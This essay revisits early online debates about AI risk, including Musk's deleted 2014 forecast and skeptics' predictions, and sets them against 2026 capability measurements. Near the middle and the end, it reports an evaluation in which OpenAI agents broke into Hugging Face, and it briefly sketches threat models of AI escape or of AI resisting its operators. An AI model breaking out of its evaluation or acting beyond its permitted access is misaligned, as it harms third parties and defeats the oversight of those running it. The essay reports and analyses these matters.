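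In a later Hacker News thread, evilcat1337's *Superintelligence–10 Years Later* (2024), hiAndrewQuinn wrote that people with very different aims nearly all find money useful, and an AI probably would too. But a machine built to maximize a surfing score would not get tired of surfing and go to bed, as people do. robertlagrant answered that all the concrete examples of the danger seemed to involve an AI "with godlike powers". That objection is fair, because Bostrom's argument explains why a machine might resist its operators but not how it would defeat them.

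### Jobs, surveillance and weapons

Other commenters thought other problems were more urgent. On 13 August 2014, ten days after Musk's tweets, netcraft asked what would happen to 3.6 million truck, delivery and taxi drivers once vehicles drove themselves. chubot worried that a company like Facebook or Google might decide to sway an election. When someone in jonbaer's thread looked forward to drones that could recognize most of the objects around them, the first reply was "Shoot the terrorist", and another person added that the same drone could assassinate a senator. A third commenter said that drones make it easier to win public support for wars, because fewer of a country's own soldiers die.

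In 2016 or 2017, a commenter complained that people worried about AI hardly mentioned wealth concentration, mass surveillance and mass unemployment, which were already under way. The commenter also asked why, if they cared about unlikely catastrophes, they didn't work on protecting against biological weapons, which were about as dangerous and clearly possible.

The strongest version of this objection came from a skeptic who granted that machines could be vastly more intelligent than people, and asked how one would harm anybody. The answers were that it might trick a laboratory into making a virus, take over insecure household devices, or fool Russia and America into launching missiles at each other. The skeptic was already very concerned about laboratories, insecure devices and missile systems, would have been even if AI were impossible, and found it hard to see what superintelligence added.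 One answer is that it adds an attacker, but the objection still has force, because better security would help against human attackers too.

The best reply to the general complaint was that preparing for lost jobs and making advanced AI controllable are "two different problems to solve, on different timescales", and that both deserve smart people's time. That is convincing as long as funding one doesn't leave the other short of money, and Musk's $10 million was not going to make much difference to truck drivers.

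### Musk's deleted forecast

In November 2014, Musk posted a comment under Lanier's talk on the website Edge, but it soon disappeared. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* quotes him as writing that progress in AI, not including narrow AI, was "incredibly fast". He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or "10 years at most". Some LessWrong participants suspected a hoax, but another cited a news article that said the comment was genuine and that Musk hadn't meant it for the website.

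The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024. The comment also mentions "digital superintelligences" that companies hope to keep from escaping into the internet. As a forecast of such an escape, it was wrong at both dates, because no superintelligence existed. Something closer to that forecast happened in July 2026, about twenty months after the later deadline, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

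Musk's wording is too vague for his prediction to be scored more strictly. He said that the *risk* fell within five years, and a risk can be real even if nothing happens. "Seriously dangerous" could also mean many things. One LessWrong participant would have counted the loss of 10% of jobs to bots, or programs that beat people at the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Another thought these were ordinary policy problems. A third proposed a bet in which Musk would get $100 immediately and owe "a squillion dollars" if there was no general AI in ten years. The bet at least had a deadline and named a specific event, although the participants would still have had to agree on what general AI is.

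Some critics of the warning made worse forecasts. The most scornful participant in the discussion called fears of human-level AI pseudo-scientific, but expected AI to beat people at a wide range of tasks by 2018.

### The skeptics' claims in 2026

Skeptics often conflated the claims that dangerous AI wouldn't come soon, that it would never come, and that it wasn't worth preparing for. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

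The prediction of "not soon" held up well over the periods Musk named. A LessWrong participant with a technical background said that the remaining hurdles were not "5-10 year hurdles", which was right about superintelligence. Skeptics who extended the claim to later years were less accurate. On Hacker News in August 2019, scottlocklin wrote that nothing resembling AI existed, and guessed that in five years machine learning would be "about as useful as it is now", with no profitable companies based on AI. By August 2024, chatbots were writing essays and computer code for huge numbers of people. The guess about profits looks better, since the leading chatbot companies were still losing money.

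Predictions of "not ever" have held up poorly where they were specific enough to test. The commenter who thought computers could never fully understand language can still say they don't, but people now give computers complicated instructions in ordinary English and get working software back. Programmers doubted this too in an exchange from early 2016, when one said that automating their own jobs wasn't happening any time soon and another called programming "an exceptionally ill-defined task", unlike the board game Go.

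METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives an idea of how far AI has advanced. METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, that length was about an hour on METR's largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

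These figures don't settle the dispute over self-improvement. Each gain is twice the previous one when measured in hours but the same size when measured in doublings. The companies also had more chips and money each year. But METR's results make the experiment more realistic than it was in 2015, when no AI could have done enough of the research to be worth measuring.

The strongest current doubts are no longer about whether the technology works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, as the programmer's remark about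 ill-defined work would suggest. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the open question is how quickly. Kapoor and colleagues still hold the view from *AI as Normal Technology* that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's impact.

A danger that is decades away can still be worth preparing for now, because the preparation may also take decades. The scornful LessWrong participant had mocked the idea of scientists "so incompetent that their experiments break out of the lab" and kill everyone. In the Hugging Face incident, an experiment did break out of the lab, though nobody died.

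The computer scientist Cal Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he argues that people chasing it can do harm whether or not they ever reach it. He calls OpenAI's conduct over a hacking test negligent, and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would win a navigation challenge. Kapoor and colleagues call the resilience of society the most neglected defense against AI risks. The Hacker News skeptic who worried about laboratories and insecure devices was asking for something similar in 2015.
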